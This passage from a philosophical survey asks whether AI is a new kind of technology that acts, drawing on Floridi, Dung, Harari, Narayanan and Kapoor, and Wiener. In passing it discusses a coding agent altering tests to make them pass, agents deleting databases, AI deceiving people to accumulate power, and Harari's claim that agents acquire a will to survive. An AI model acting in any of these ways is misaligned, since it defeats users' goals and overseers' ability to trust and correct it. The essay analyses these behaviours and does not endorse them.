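Floridi concedes that many things don't have a fixed order. Scissors are first-order when someone uses them to cut a rose stem, second-order when someone uses them to cut paper, and third-order when a factory robot uses them to cut cloth. Similarly, a clock may tell a person the time, help a cook with a pressure cooker, or start a scheduled task on a computer. He thinks this means only that people must apply the distinction carefully.

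The concession is sensible, but it means that Floridi's orders classify uses. The claim that AI is a third-order technology can therefore be true or false only of a particular use. A language model that helps a birdwatcher identify a bird from a photograph is arguably first-order. When a lawyer uses the same model to shorten a contract, it is second-order if documents count as technology, as paper does for Floridi. It is third-order when a program sends it error messages and passes its output to another program.

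It is also unclear which of the three things the order describes. Strictly, it describes the one in the middle. But someone who says that AI uses other technologies treats AI as the user, and Floridi gives examples of both positions, with a modem as a go-between and a trading program as a user of stock exchanges.

Koutamanis objects to the scissors example for a related reason. He thinks the robot is the third-order technology and the scissors remain first- or second-order no matter who or what holds them. He adds that real scissors are more specialised than the example suggests. Pruning shears suit branches up to about two centimetres thick, and tailor's scissors suit cloth.

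His usage is closer to how people talk about AI, since they mean the robot and not its scissors. But it also brings back the idea that a device has an order of its own, which makes the clock hard to classify.

### The orders in a building

Koutamanis works at the architecture faculty in Delft and mainly wants to help designers see how the parts of a building depend on each other. Too many accidents still happen on stairs, he writes, although regulators and designers pay close attention to them. Studies of doors often concentrate on the handle and neglect the rest. He combines Floridi's orders with affordances in the psychologists' sense. Whether someone can climb a stair depends on the height of the steps relative to their legs, but also on the handrail, the light, and whether they have an injured knee or a small child with them.

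He makes two changes to Floridi's scheme. One is to require that every chain end in the surroundings. A screw that goes into a tree trunk needs only the trunk, but a screw in a car's door panel also needs an expanding anchor. A designer who considers only the screw will miss the need for the anchor.

The other change lets a designer merge a technology with its neighbour when the two work as one. For example, a road merges with the ground, and sunglasses with their wearer. Floridi calls a drill second-order because it works on drill bits. Koutamanis prefers to treat the drill and its bit as one first-order technology because the bit stays with the drill, unlike a screw, which stays in the wood.

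A person opening a door usually touches only the handle. Turning it works the lock, pushing it works the hinges, and if the door is locked, the person notices this through the handle too. The person needs only a vague idea of this chain of parts to go through the door, but a designer may have to consider every part. Drawing the chain can also reveal alternatives. For example, the owner of a workshop with harmful fumes can give people goggles, which changes the human end of the chain, or put a filter on the machine, which changes the surroundings.

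The paper consists of worked examples and doesn't test whether designers who draw such chains build safer stairs, so its practical value is unknown. Its idea of merging also makes it harder to use the orders to find out whether AI is new. If we merge the coding agent, the compiler and the server into "the computer", the chain shows a person using a computer to repair a web page. The third-order link disappears, although the technologies still do the same things. Koutamanis would choose the level of detail to suit the purpose. That works well for designing doors, but it means that whoever draws a chain partly decides how many third-order links it has.

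### Is a thermostat already third-order?

Koutamanis gives the automatic gearbox as an example of a third-order technology, because it changes gear in place of the driver. If he is right, the class is much older than present AI and may be older than the computer.

In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends and closes a switch, which starts the boiler. The thermostat, the switch and the boiler are all technologies, and no person has to do anything. The eighteenth-century governor controlled a steam valve in much the same way, so by this pattern alone, both devices are third-order.

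Floridi would exclude thermostats that work by a bending strip of metal, because they lack autonomous processing. The heating systems he lists monitor a household and adapt to its habits. In 2014 he described the Nest, a thermostat that starts setting the temperature by itself after about a week of use.

This requirement isn't part of the triples, but his claim that computing is new depends mostly on it. If only technologies that process information can be users, then no technology was a user before information-processing machines existed. The words "regularly and normally" don't support the claim, since thermostats have switched boilers on every winter for generations. His claim is more convincing as one about variety, where the difference is important but one of degree. A thermostat uses one boiler in one way, while a computer can use a printer and then a stock exchange.

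On any reading, the third order doesn't single out AI, because it also includes modems, which follow fixed rules. This is understandable, since Floridi was writing about computing in general, years before language models could write useful programs.

A remark Floridi made in 2014 suggests one way AI agents might differ from modems. He thought a lack of shared standards was among the greatest obstacles to connecting household devices, and that anyone who invented an affordable gadget to link them all would soon be a billionaire. Two modems can communicate only because engineers agreed on a protocol beforehand, but a coding agent can often use a program that nobody adapted for it, by producing the commands a person would have typed. It can therefore act as a user of far more technologies than a modem can, a difference that Floridi's orders don't reflect.

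### Technologies that improve or create others

The triples also don't show whether a use produces anything new. A coding agent is part of a third-order chain both when it has another program restart a server and when it runs a compiler to produce a better compiler. Economists care a great deal about this difference, and they have two classes for technologies that help create other technologies.

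The first class is the general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argued that a few such technologies drive whole eras of economic growth. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. A general-purpose technology has three characteristics, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg:

- Many industries use it as an input.
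- It has a lot of room for technical improvement.
- It makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. They call this innovational complementarity.

For example, once a washing machine manufacturer can buy good small electric motors cheaply, its own research is more likely to lead to something that people will buy. Its sales then give motor makers a reason to improve their motors. But each company pays for its own research, while part of the benefit goes to the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late".

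The second class is the method of invention, which *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) defines as an invention that makes research and development more efficient. The gain may come from better observation, analysis, communication or organisation. The paper gives the compound microscope as an example. The economist Zvi Griliches used the idea in 1957 to describe hybrid corn. Breeders had found a procedure for producing superior corn for particular regions, and the procedure was worth more than any single variety.

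In a Federal Reserve paper, Baily and colleagues contrast both classes with the light bulb. They explain that such an invention speeds up productivity growth while people are adopting it. Once everyone has it, output per hour stays permanently higher but grows no faster than it did before.

Suppose, for illustration, that output per hour would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year. A light bulb adds 10 percent to output per hour over ten years and nothing afterwards. A method of invention raises growth to 1.5 percent a year for as long as its effect lasts. After ten years, the light bulb is ahead, with a gain of 10 percent against about 5. The method of invention catches up after roughly nineteen years, and after fifty years its gain is about 28 percent. A new technology can therefore look disappointing for a long time and still be the more important one.

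Economists have put AI in both classes. In 2018, Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern suggested that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might become a general-purpose method of invention. In 2025, Baily and colleagues concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They added that its contribution will depend on how quickly people adopt it, and that economies have historically been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. In *Generative AI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues still saw great uncertainty about the timing and size of its economic effects.

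These classes are largely independent of Floridi's orders. The compound microscope is first-order when a biologist uses it to look at pond water, but it is also a method of invention. A thermostat may be third-order, but it has never transformed an economy. The economists' classes also have the practical advantage that they can be checked against data. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that their analysis has implications for research spending and productivity that economists could in principle estimate, whereas it is hard to think of a measurement that would count against Floridi's triples.

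But being a general-purpose technology wouldn't make AI a new kind of thing, since the steam engine is also a general-purpose technology. The economists' classes also don't depend on who operates the technology. A steam engine with a stoker shovelling coal and an electric motor on a timer both belong to that class. The microscope counts as a method of invention even though biologists have to look through it, and a system that planned and ran experiments without a biologist would count as one too.

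## What must a machine have before it counts as an agent?

In Floridi's scheme of orders, a modem and a coding agent can both be users of other technology. That doesn't settle whether either one acts, because philosophers and engineers disagree about what acting requires.

In the standard philosophical view, as summarised in Striano's *Can artificial agents act?*, agency is the ability to act intentionally, and intentional acts stem from the agent's mental states. A woman who opens a window because she wants fresh air is acting, but a gust that blows it open is not. This definition excludes every machine without beliefs and desires. Computer scientists wanted a word for programs that respond to their surroundings, so they used a much looser definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it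 through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Most of the accounts that philosophers have proposed for AI lie between these two definitions.

### Three conditions that need no mind

In 2004 Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed conditions that a system could meet without consciousness, intentions or free will. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, rejects the proposal but restates its conditions:

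- The system is interactive, meaning that it influences its environment and the environment influences it.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can operate on its own initiative and not only in reaction to events.
- It is adaptive, meaning that it learns from earlier interactions and adjusts its behaviour.

His example is a self-driving car that receives news of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. He thinks the car meets all three conditions, but the third, adaptivity, is doubtful. A route planner with fixed rules would also avoid a blocked road, and it would do the same tomorrow. The car would be adaptive if, after meeting roadworks on the same bridge every Monday, it began to avoid the bridge on Mondays.

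The third condition excludes the simplest automata, such as a thermostat with a metal strip, which responds to cold in the same way for as long as it lasts. A thermostat that learns a household's habits arguably meets all three conditions, though few people would call it an agent.

Floridi and Sanders also held that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of description, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Suppose one observer watches a coding agent do a single job. The agent's first repair fails and it tries a different one, so the system adapts. A second observer compares the agent's neural network on Monday and on Friday and finds that none of its numbers has changed, so at that level the system hasn't adapted.

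Both observers are right, even though Figà-Talamanca reads the three conditions as being about the system's own properties, whatever anyone thinks of it. These ideas are compatible because an observer only chooses which question to ask about the system, and the answer depends on its properties.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued from the success of ChatGPT that engineers had separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. In his view, language models don't think, reason or understand. They work statistically on the form of a text, while people work on its meaning, yet the results are often just as good.

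Floridi doesn't count everything that has an effect as an agent. A sea wave changes the beach, but it can't learn to change it in a better way. A language model can improve through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, gives his practical advice to stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agent it is.

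Floridi explained the argument with two comparisons in a 2025 interview with Public Seminar. In the first, a visitor who finds clean dishes can't tell whether Floridi or his dishwasher cleaned them, though the two work differently. In the second, an AI system assembles a million-piece jigsaw puzzle on a transparent screen. A person on one side sees Raphael's *School of Athens* take shape and assumes that whoever is assembling it knows which pieces are sky. The system, on the other side, has only white pieces and matches them by shape.

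The dishwasher example shows that a good result, such as clean dishes, is poor evidence for either the presence or the absence of understanding. Floridi's conclusion that understanding is absent therefore has to come from the puzzle, where he stipulates that the pieces are white. His opponents dispute whether this stipulation holds for language models, and to find out, someone would have to look for traces of the picture inside the network.

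In 2023 he also cited mistakes, such as ChatGPT's failure to identify Laura as the only daughter of Laura's mother. That mistake came from a January 2023 version, so it is weak evidence about later models. The distinction between form and meaning doesn't depend on such mistakes, which also means that no improvement in performance could count against it.

Striano thinks agency and intelligence are harder to separate than Floridi suggests. Plants act purposefully and often successfully, and some botanists call them intelligent because they learn from their environment, defend themselves and solve problems. Whether plants have agency without intelligence therefore depends on what "intelligence" means, and Floridi told Public Seminar that he had counted more than twenty meanings. If intelligence is the ability to learn to solve problems, then the feature that distinguishes a language model from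 a wave already gives the model some intelligence. If it is the ability to grasp meaning, then bacteria, which reliably avoid harmful substances, were acting without intelligence long before engineers built machines that do. Floridi could accept the point about bacteria, since what he calls new is that people have built something that acts without intelligence.

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes both halves of his claim, denying that the models lack intelligence and questioning whether they are agents. It would reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to", as answering a letter is up to a person. Few things seem to be up to a chat model in that sense, since it can output a refusal but can't choose to respond later.

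### Agency as a profile

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the search for a single dividing line. He describes a system's agency as a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimum, the system brings about certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after a disturbance, so that it helps to predict its behaviour in terms of goals. A chess program qualifies, but a pocket calculator doesn't. At the high level, the system represents how good different outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and it selects the action with the highest expected value.
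- Autonomy. At the minimum, the system starts its own activity, which a television can't do. At the high level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in, and it can acquire new goals, as cats do.
- Efficacy. The system changes the world without needing a person to carry out its output. Efficacy is low if a person supervises and assists, and high if the system succeeds in the physical world with no help or monitoring.
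- Planning. The system takes steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later, and it has learned to do so. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- Intentionality. The system acts for reasons, which means that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung assumes that this doesn't require consciousness, and he admits that the assumption is controversial.

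The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a 50% chance of gaining 10 and a 50% chance of gaining nothing has an expected value of 5, which is higher than that of an action certain to gain 4.

Psychologists can test for the high level of goal-directedness in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, the value of the food was guiding it. If it presses as much as before, it was following a habit.

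Dung rates ChatGPT but not a thermostat or a coding agent, so the table also applies his criteria to those two. The thermostat is a simple one with a metal strip.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chat model without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Barely minimal. It restores the temperature after someone opens a window, but anyone who knows about the strip can predict this without mentioning a goal. | Minimal. Dung thinks that the goal of accurate text prediction helps to predict such models. | Minimal, but clearer. When a repair fails the tests, the system tries others. |
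| Autonomy | Minimal. It switches the heating on without a request, but it learns nothing. | None. It is idle until someone sends a prompt, although training shaped its replies. | Borderline. It usually needs a request to start, and then continues through many steps without another. |
| Efficacy | High by the letter of the definition. It warms a real room with nobody watching. | None. A person has to act on the text. | Low while a user supervises it, and higher if it runs unattended on live systems. |
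| Planning | None. Its one response is built in. | Minimal at most. Training can favour steps that pay off later, but only within a conversation. | Moderate. It runs tests in order to find a fault, and finds the fault in order to repair it. |
| Intentionality | None. It has no beliefs. | Unclear. It can output reasons, but they may have played no part in producing its answer. | Unclear, for the same reason. |

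Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on all five dimensions and ahead on some. By this rule, the coding agent has more agency than the chat model. But the rule doesn't rank the thermostat against the chat model, because the thermostat is ahead on autonomy and efficacy while the chat model may be ahead on planning. Surprisingly, it also doesn't rank the thermostat below the coding agent, because the thermostat needs neither a request nor a supervisor.

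This result shows a weakness in the efficacy dimension, which measures how little a system depends on people but not how much it can do. The same dimension implies that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. Dung accepts this and adds that they are still agents. His view is reasonable as a description of what they can do without help, but it sounds wrong as a judgment of how far they are agents.

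Agency therefore comes in degrees along each dimension, but the degrees don't add up to a single score. Dung's only firm requirement is that an agent be at least minimally goal-directed. A robot that moved entirely at random might start by itself and knock over a vase, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal. Even this requirement is a little vague, because talking about goals may help a lot in predicting a chess program but hardly at all in predicting a thermostat.

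Dung assumes from the start that machines can be agents, which a sceptic may object to. He defends the assumption as useful, because a definition that excluded all machines couldn't describe the difference between a calculator and a chess program. He leaves open the possibility that research will one day show that agency needs a living body.

### Expectation and surprise

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; updated July 2026), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, also describes agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and the autonomy to exercise the other six without outside control. The basic list doesn't include conscious reflection or moral judgement.

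A motion-sensitive light switch has a fixed response to a stimulus and hardly any agency. The larva of a sponge is also near the bottom of the range. It has no proper nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust has about as much agency as the larva. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

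Chai and Railton emphasise that the capacities work together. An agent expects a result, acts, and learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. This account explains better than Dung's dimensions why a thermostat seems so much less agentic than a coding agent. If the boiler breaks down, the metal strip keeps the switch closed all night, because nothing in the thermostat represents what should have happened. A coding agent can change its next step after a failed repair.

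#### Whose goals are they?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, and deny that current AI systems have genuine agency or autonomy. One of their reasons is that these systems work within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. "Pre-programmed" is a poor description of a coding agent, whose user may have typed the objective a minute ago in an ordinary sentence. But the objective still comes from outside the system, and Chai and Railton agree that this is true of most goals of current systems.

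They still call the systems agents, which fits ordinary usage. A removal man who carries a piano up the stairs is acting, even though a customer chose the piano and the stairs. Formosa and colleagues could answer that he is free to put the piano down and quit. But that freedom is autonomy in the strong sense, and someone can carry a piano without exercising it.

Some biologists and philosophers require instead that an agent's behaviour serve its own survival. Figà-Talamanca uses this requirement to argue against AI agency. When a self-driving car low on fuel heads for a petrol station, he says, the AI system is preserving the car rather than itself. The requirement separates living things from present machines, but it seems too strict as a test of action. A man who runs back into a burning house to save his neighbour's child is certainly acting, though not to stay alive.

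### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca's main argument against Floridi and Sanders is a comparison with an octopus. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When the octopus brings food to its mouth, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it has to bend, without the brain. A severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours.

He argues that an octopus's tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptive, so it should count as an agent under Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Yet its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks the behaviour of AI systems is likewise meaningful only in relation to their users or to the wider arrangement of people and machines around them. He would call these systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is a part of the surroundings that someone uses for a purpose. AI systems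 are responsive because their behaviour can change somewhat independently of the user, and contested because it can be hard to say whose action the result was.

Unlike talk of tools, the comparison captures how a part can do a great deal by itself without having a purpose of its own. It has two weak points. The first is that the tentacle may not meet the third condition. Figà-Talamanca concedes that the central brain stores what the octopus learns about objects, and he claims only that the tentacle is adaptive in coordinating its movements. If the tentacle doesn't learn in the required sense, it isn't a counterexample.

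Second, a part of a larger whole can still be an agent. An accountant's entries make sense only as part of a company's bookkeeping, but the accountant still acts. Chai and Railton make the same point about organised groups, which can be agents and also consist of agents. Figà-Talamanca might reply that the accountant has a life outside the company, whereas nobody would say that of a coding agent. The reply is fair, but it depends on the machine's lack of goals of its own, so the tentacle comparison adds little to the argument.

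### Agency as something people grant

All the accounts so far look for agency in the system. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think this is a mistake because they see agency as arising in interactions between people, or between people and things. In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar gives clues about who a speaker sees as the doer of an action, so anthropologists can study how people attribute agency without first deciding who really has it.

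Their own definition comes from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman and has two parts. The first is flexibility, the capacity to control one's behaviour, shape it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. The second is accountability, which means that others praise or blame the agent and recognise its rights and duties to do certain things and to give reasons for them.

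Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from mid-1990s AI research. All six included control and purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability, an obligation to return a favour. Timaite and Castelle chose the six as typical examples, so the comparison doesn't show how common this omission was.

Timaite and Castelle suggest some questions for people who use AI agents. Would you blame the system for a failure, given that current models don't go on to learn from it? Would you hold it answerable, when its later explanations have a doubtful connection to its earlier output? Would you give it a present and expect one back? They conclude that if these questions sound absurd, the system isn't yet an agent.

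People sometimes attribute agency to things that don't deserve it. A driver may shout at a car that won't start, for example. This is a problem for the view that a machine is an agent whenever people treat it as one. Timaite and Castelle answer it by requiring that people consistently hold the system accountable, or that the law does. But people would presumably want a reason to treat a machine that way, and the obvious reasons are facts about what it can do. Two of Timaite and Castelle's own questions, about whether a model keeps learning and whether its explanations are reliable, depend on such facts. Their account is more convincing about who should answer for a machine than about whether the machine acts.

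Timaite and Castelle warn that if a firm can persuade the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product for a failure instead of the firm. This warning doesn't depend on the rest of their theory. They are especially worried about proposals to make AI agents legal persons, which would allow what they call "agency washing".

Striano raises the opposite worry, that people may blame builders for too much. He says that holding them responsible for everything a trained system later does would be like holding his parents or teachers responsible for the article he is writing. But parents don't usually sell their children's services or decide when to withdraw them from the market. A company that does both with an AI system has far more control over it than Striano's teachers have over him, whether or not the system is called an agent.

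### What depends on the answer

Minimal goal-directedness is enough for prediction. Someone who thinks of a coding agent as trying to make the tests pass can foresee that it might alter a test instead of repairing the program. This kind of prediction is useful whether or not the system has beliefs, so it would be just as useful for a tentacle. The difficult part is choosing the right goal, because "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" lead to the same predictions until the system can achieve one without the other.

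Designers need to know in more detail how far a system can run by itself, what it can change, and how far ahead it can plan. Dung thinks these dimensions also matter to the fear that a very capable AI system might accumulate power against people's interests. If a system can affect the world only through people, they can stop helping it once they notice something wrong. He adds that this protection is incomplete, because the system might deceive those people or someone might deliberately use it to do harm. A designer can still limit what a coding agent can change by removing its access to the live database, without first deciding whether it acts for reasons.

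Moral blame requires the most. We blame people partly because they could have recognised a reason against what they did. That ability is close to the top of Dung's scale of intentionality, where the evidence about AI is weakest. Some philosophers think that a certain kind of agency would also give a machine moral status, so that it would matter for its own sake. Dung doesn't commit himself to this, but he suggests that the relevant ability may be endorsing one's own interests on reflection.

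Chai and Railton point out that society holds some agents accountable without supposing that they have feelings or a unified mind. It can fine a corporation, declare it bankrupt or break it up, and they think the law could treat AI agents similarly. But a fine deters a corporation because the corporation has money and managers who want to keep it. A coding agent that deletes a shop's customer records has no money to pay for the loss, and unless someone saves a note for it or retrains the model, the mistake won't change how it does its next job.

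## Is AI the first technology that acts, or the latest of many?

Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known case that AI is the first technology to act. Skeptics can object either that AI doesn't act or that earlier machines already did. By the looser definitions of agency, even a robot vacuum cleaner acts a little. Harari's critics mostly answer that AI is a tool, but older machines are a bigger problem for his argument.

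### Harari's argument

In his April 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari argued that AI can produce ideas, whereas the printing press and radio only spread people's ideas. He still called the new systems tools. That September, he told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). He said atom bombs couldn't decide anything, so a human had to decide to bomb Hiroshima.

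The fullest version comes from Harari, in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks. It amounts to this:

1. An invention adds to people's power as long as people decide how to use it.
2. People decided how to use every earlier invention, because none of them could process information and make decisions by itself.
3. AI can do this, and it can also produce new ideas by itself.
4. So AI is the first technology that is an agent and not a tool.
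5. An agent can make decisions in people's place, so AI may take power away from them.

By then he had stopped calling AI a tool, but he had already said in 2023 that it makes decisions, so the word "agent" adds little to the argument.

At Davos in January 2026, Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and can also invent new knives, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He also discussed legal persons, which are entities that can own property or go to court. Some corporations and Hindu gods have this status, but human executives or trustees make their decisions. He said an AI system could make its own decisions.

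The main difficulty is what "decide" means. In *Nexus*, Harari's examples of computers that already make decisions involve mortgages, jobs and prison. In the mortgage case, a bank has chosen what the software is for, and the software sorts the applicants. Since the 1950s, American lenders have used scorecards that award points for things like a steady job and rule out anyone below a set total. If sorting applicants counts as deciding, premise 2 is false.

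The knife example sets a more demanding standard for acting, because the knife chooses between a meal and a murder and so chooses its own purpose. No earlier machine did that, which would make premise 2 true. But a mortgage program doesn't do it either, so premise 3 would need other evidence. Harari told the Davos audience that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which would be a purpose of their own, but he gave no example.

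"Decide" could also mean choosing how to reach a given goal in situations that nobody foresaw. AI does much more of this than a scorecard, so the argument would show a large difference of degree, which is less than Harari claims. His warning about power is easier to defend than his claim about novelty, because a bank can lose control of its own lending through software that has no purposes.

### The case that AI is a tool

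In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied directly to Harari. She says people present AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and she places Harari's view in the first group. She also rejects talk of collaboration, because she thinks partners need a similar capacity for intentional action and responsibility.

She holds that an agent needs forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (monitoring and correcting what one does) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and motives). She says that machines currently lack them, but she doesn't discuss each one separately. A coding agent that outlines a plan, runs tests and changes course when they fail has at least something like forethought and self-reactiveness. Her claim is more plausible for intentionality and self-reflexivity.

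Margaryan also argues that AI should remain under human control. Harari would agree, and people don't normally need to demand this of a simple tool like a hammer. Her better point, which she takes from the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, is that when power seems to pass to machines, it really passes to the people who design and control them. For example, when a bank's loan program turns down an applicant, the applicant has lost power to the bank.

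In *Intelligence as a human life form*, the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris (2024) traces AI much further back, to writing. He retells Plato's story of Thoth, who offers the Egyptian king writing as a remedy for forgetting. The king fears that people will stop exercising their memories and will rely on texts that can't explain themselves. Ferraris sees the same complaint in current worries about ChatGPT.

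His main argument is that a beaver exists for no purpose beyond living, whereas people made hammers and ChatGPT to meet human needs. He concedes that genes and social norms give people outside purposes too, but thinks people also have an internal purpose, which machines lack. He also thinks that a machine "remains inert" without human intervention.

That last claim is too strong. Ferraris compares AI to an automatic lawnmower, which nobody expects to seize power. But the mower cuts the grass while its owner is out, so it is an automaton and not a tool in the strict sense, and it can injure a hedgehog without wanting anything. Ferraris thinks an AI takeover is implausible because machines have no desire for power. The enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which Harari retells in *Nexus*, has no such desire either, but it keeps fetching water because the apprentice doesn't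 know how to stop it.

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, a 2025 article in *Contemporary Aesthetics*, David Holtgrave asks what describing AI as an agent adds when a person is also involved, though he doesn't deny that it can be described that way. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the results are often far from what the painter wanted, but with practice the painter learns how to word the orders and what to expect. A visitor who sees the robot at work thinks that it made the picture, while the painter thinks of the robot as an elaborate brush. Holtgrave sides with the painter. In his view, people call AI an agent because they lack practical knowledge of how to use it, much as someone might blame a toaster for burning their hair.

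He adds that the painter doesn't need to understand how the robot works, since photographers use cameras well without knowing the physics. Some randomness in the results doesn't require a second agent either, because someone who throws dice intends the outcome to be random.

This is a good account of image generators, but knowing how to use something doesn't make its agency disappear. A foreman may know exactly what a bricklayer will do with any instruction, but the bricklayer still acts. Holtgrave accepts that a labourer can be both an agent and a tool, and limits his conclusion to weaker, nonhuman kinds of agency. But that limit relies on a difference between the bricklayer and the robot that has nothing to do with the user's ignorance.

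#### Normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended continuity on other grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. In their view, people shouldn't treat AI as a separate species and can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that inventing a method, building products from it and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the new motors. They therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

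In September 2025 they explained that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable. That November they published a statement with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of general AI existed, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon.

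So the thesis is conditional, and it mostly concerns speed and control. A technology could spread slowly and still act by itself. Harari could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about factories, but he could hardly share their confidence about control.

#### A library or a market

In 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that other people have gathered. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a single number. Nobody thinks the price is an intelligent agent, and the four researchers think it is equally misleading to see a language model as one.

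Comparing AI to a library explains well why a model can produce good legal advice without having been to court. The comparison is less helpful once someone puts the model in a harness, software that lets it take actions. A coding agent can delete a database with nobody present, whereas a library only contains instructions that a reader would have to carry out. Comparing AI to a market is also less reassuring than comparing it to a library, because a market can ruin a town without anyone deciding to.

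### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, published an article in *Science* in May 1960 about the dangers of automation. He argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. His evidence included a draughts (checkers) program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He also pointed out that machines work so much faster than people that one may finish doing the wrong thing before anyone notices. He concluded that people should be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is what they really want.

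Wiener also used the sorcerer's apprentice, more than sixty years before Harari. His industrial example was a machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the draughts program, answered in *Science* that September. A machine isn't a genie and has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after people had told it how to proceed. Ada Lovelace had similarly written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical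 Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Samuel was probably right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require them to have one. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. Samuel was explaining where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener was worried about purposes that people state badly and can't correct in time, so both can be right about the same machine. Harari and Ferraris are largely repeating this exchange, though Harari claims more than Wiener did by imagining a knife that chooses its own purpose.

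Samuel also allowed for a possible exception, the neural network. He wrote that nobody would know its internal connections, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. He wasn't worried yet, because the networks of 1960 were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If practical ones ever appeared, he thought people would have to examine them much more closely than he or Wiener had.

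J. C. R. Licklider took a third position that same year. As Margaryan recalls, he imagined people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work, but he admitted that people might remain involved more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

### Is technology as a whole out of control?

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that technology had become autonomous, though he didn't mean that any machine acts. He was describing what he called technique, meaning all the methods people have developed for doing things as efficiently as possible, including bookkeeping and advertising. In his account, people feel obliged to adopt any more efficient method that appears, and its side effects create a need for further methods. Technique therefore develops in a direction nobody chose, even though each person makes choices.

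Nobody has to buy a car. But once most families have one, the shops move to the edge of town and the buses stop running, and then the last family without a car needs one too. This happens even though each car is completely controlled by a human driver.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner accepted a more cautious version of this idea. He thought societies drift into large technical systems without considering what else those systems will require. He also described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their aims to fit the means they have. For example, a school might begin to teach mainly what a machine can mark.

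Ellul's thesis is independent of Harari's, because it could be right or wrong whether AI is only a tool or an agent. Evidence that companies feel forced to adopt AI because their competitors have done so supports Ellul's thesis, but it does not show whether the software acts.

Ellul's version is hard to test. Harari points out in his 2023 essay that after 1945 states reshaped the international order to control nuclear technology, which looks like a society choosing a direction. Ellul could reply that inspections and treaties are themselves technique. But if every successful restraint counts as technique, it is hard to imagine what would show that people were in control.

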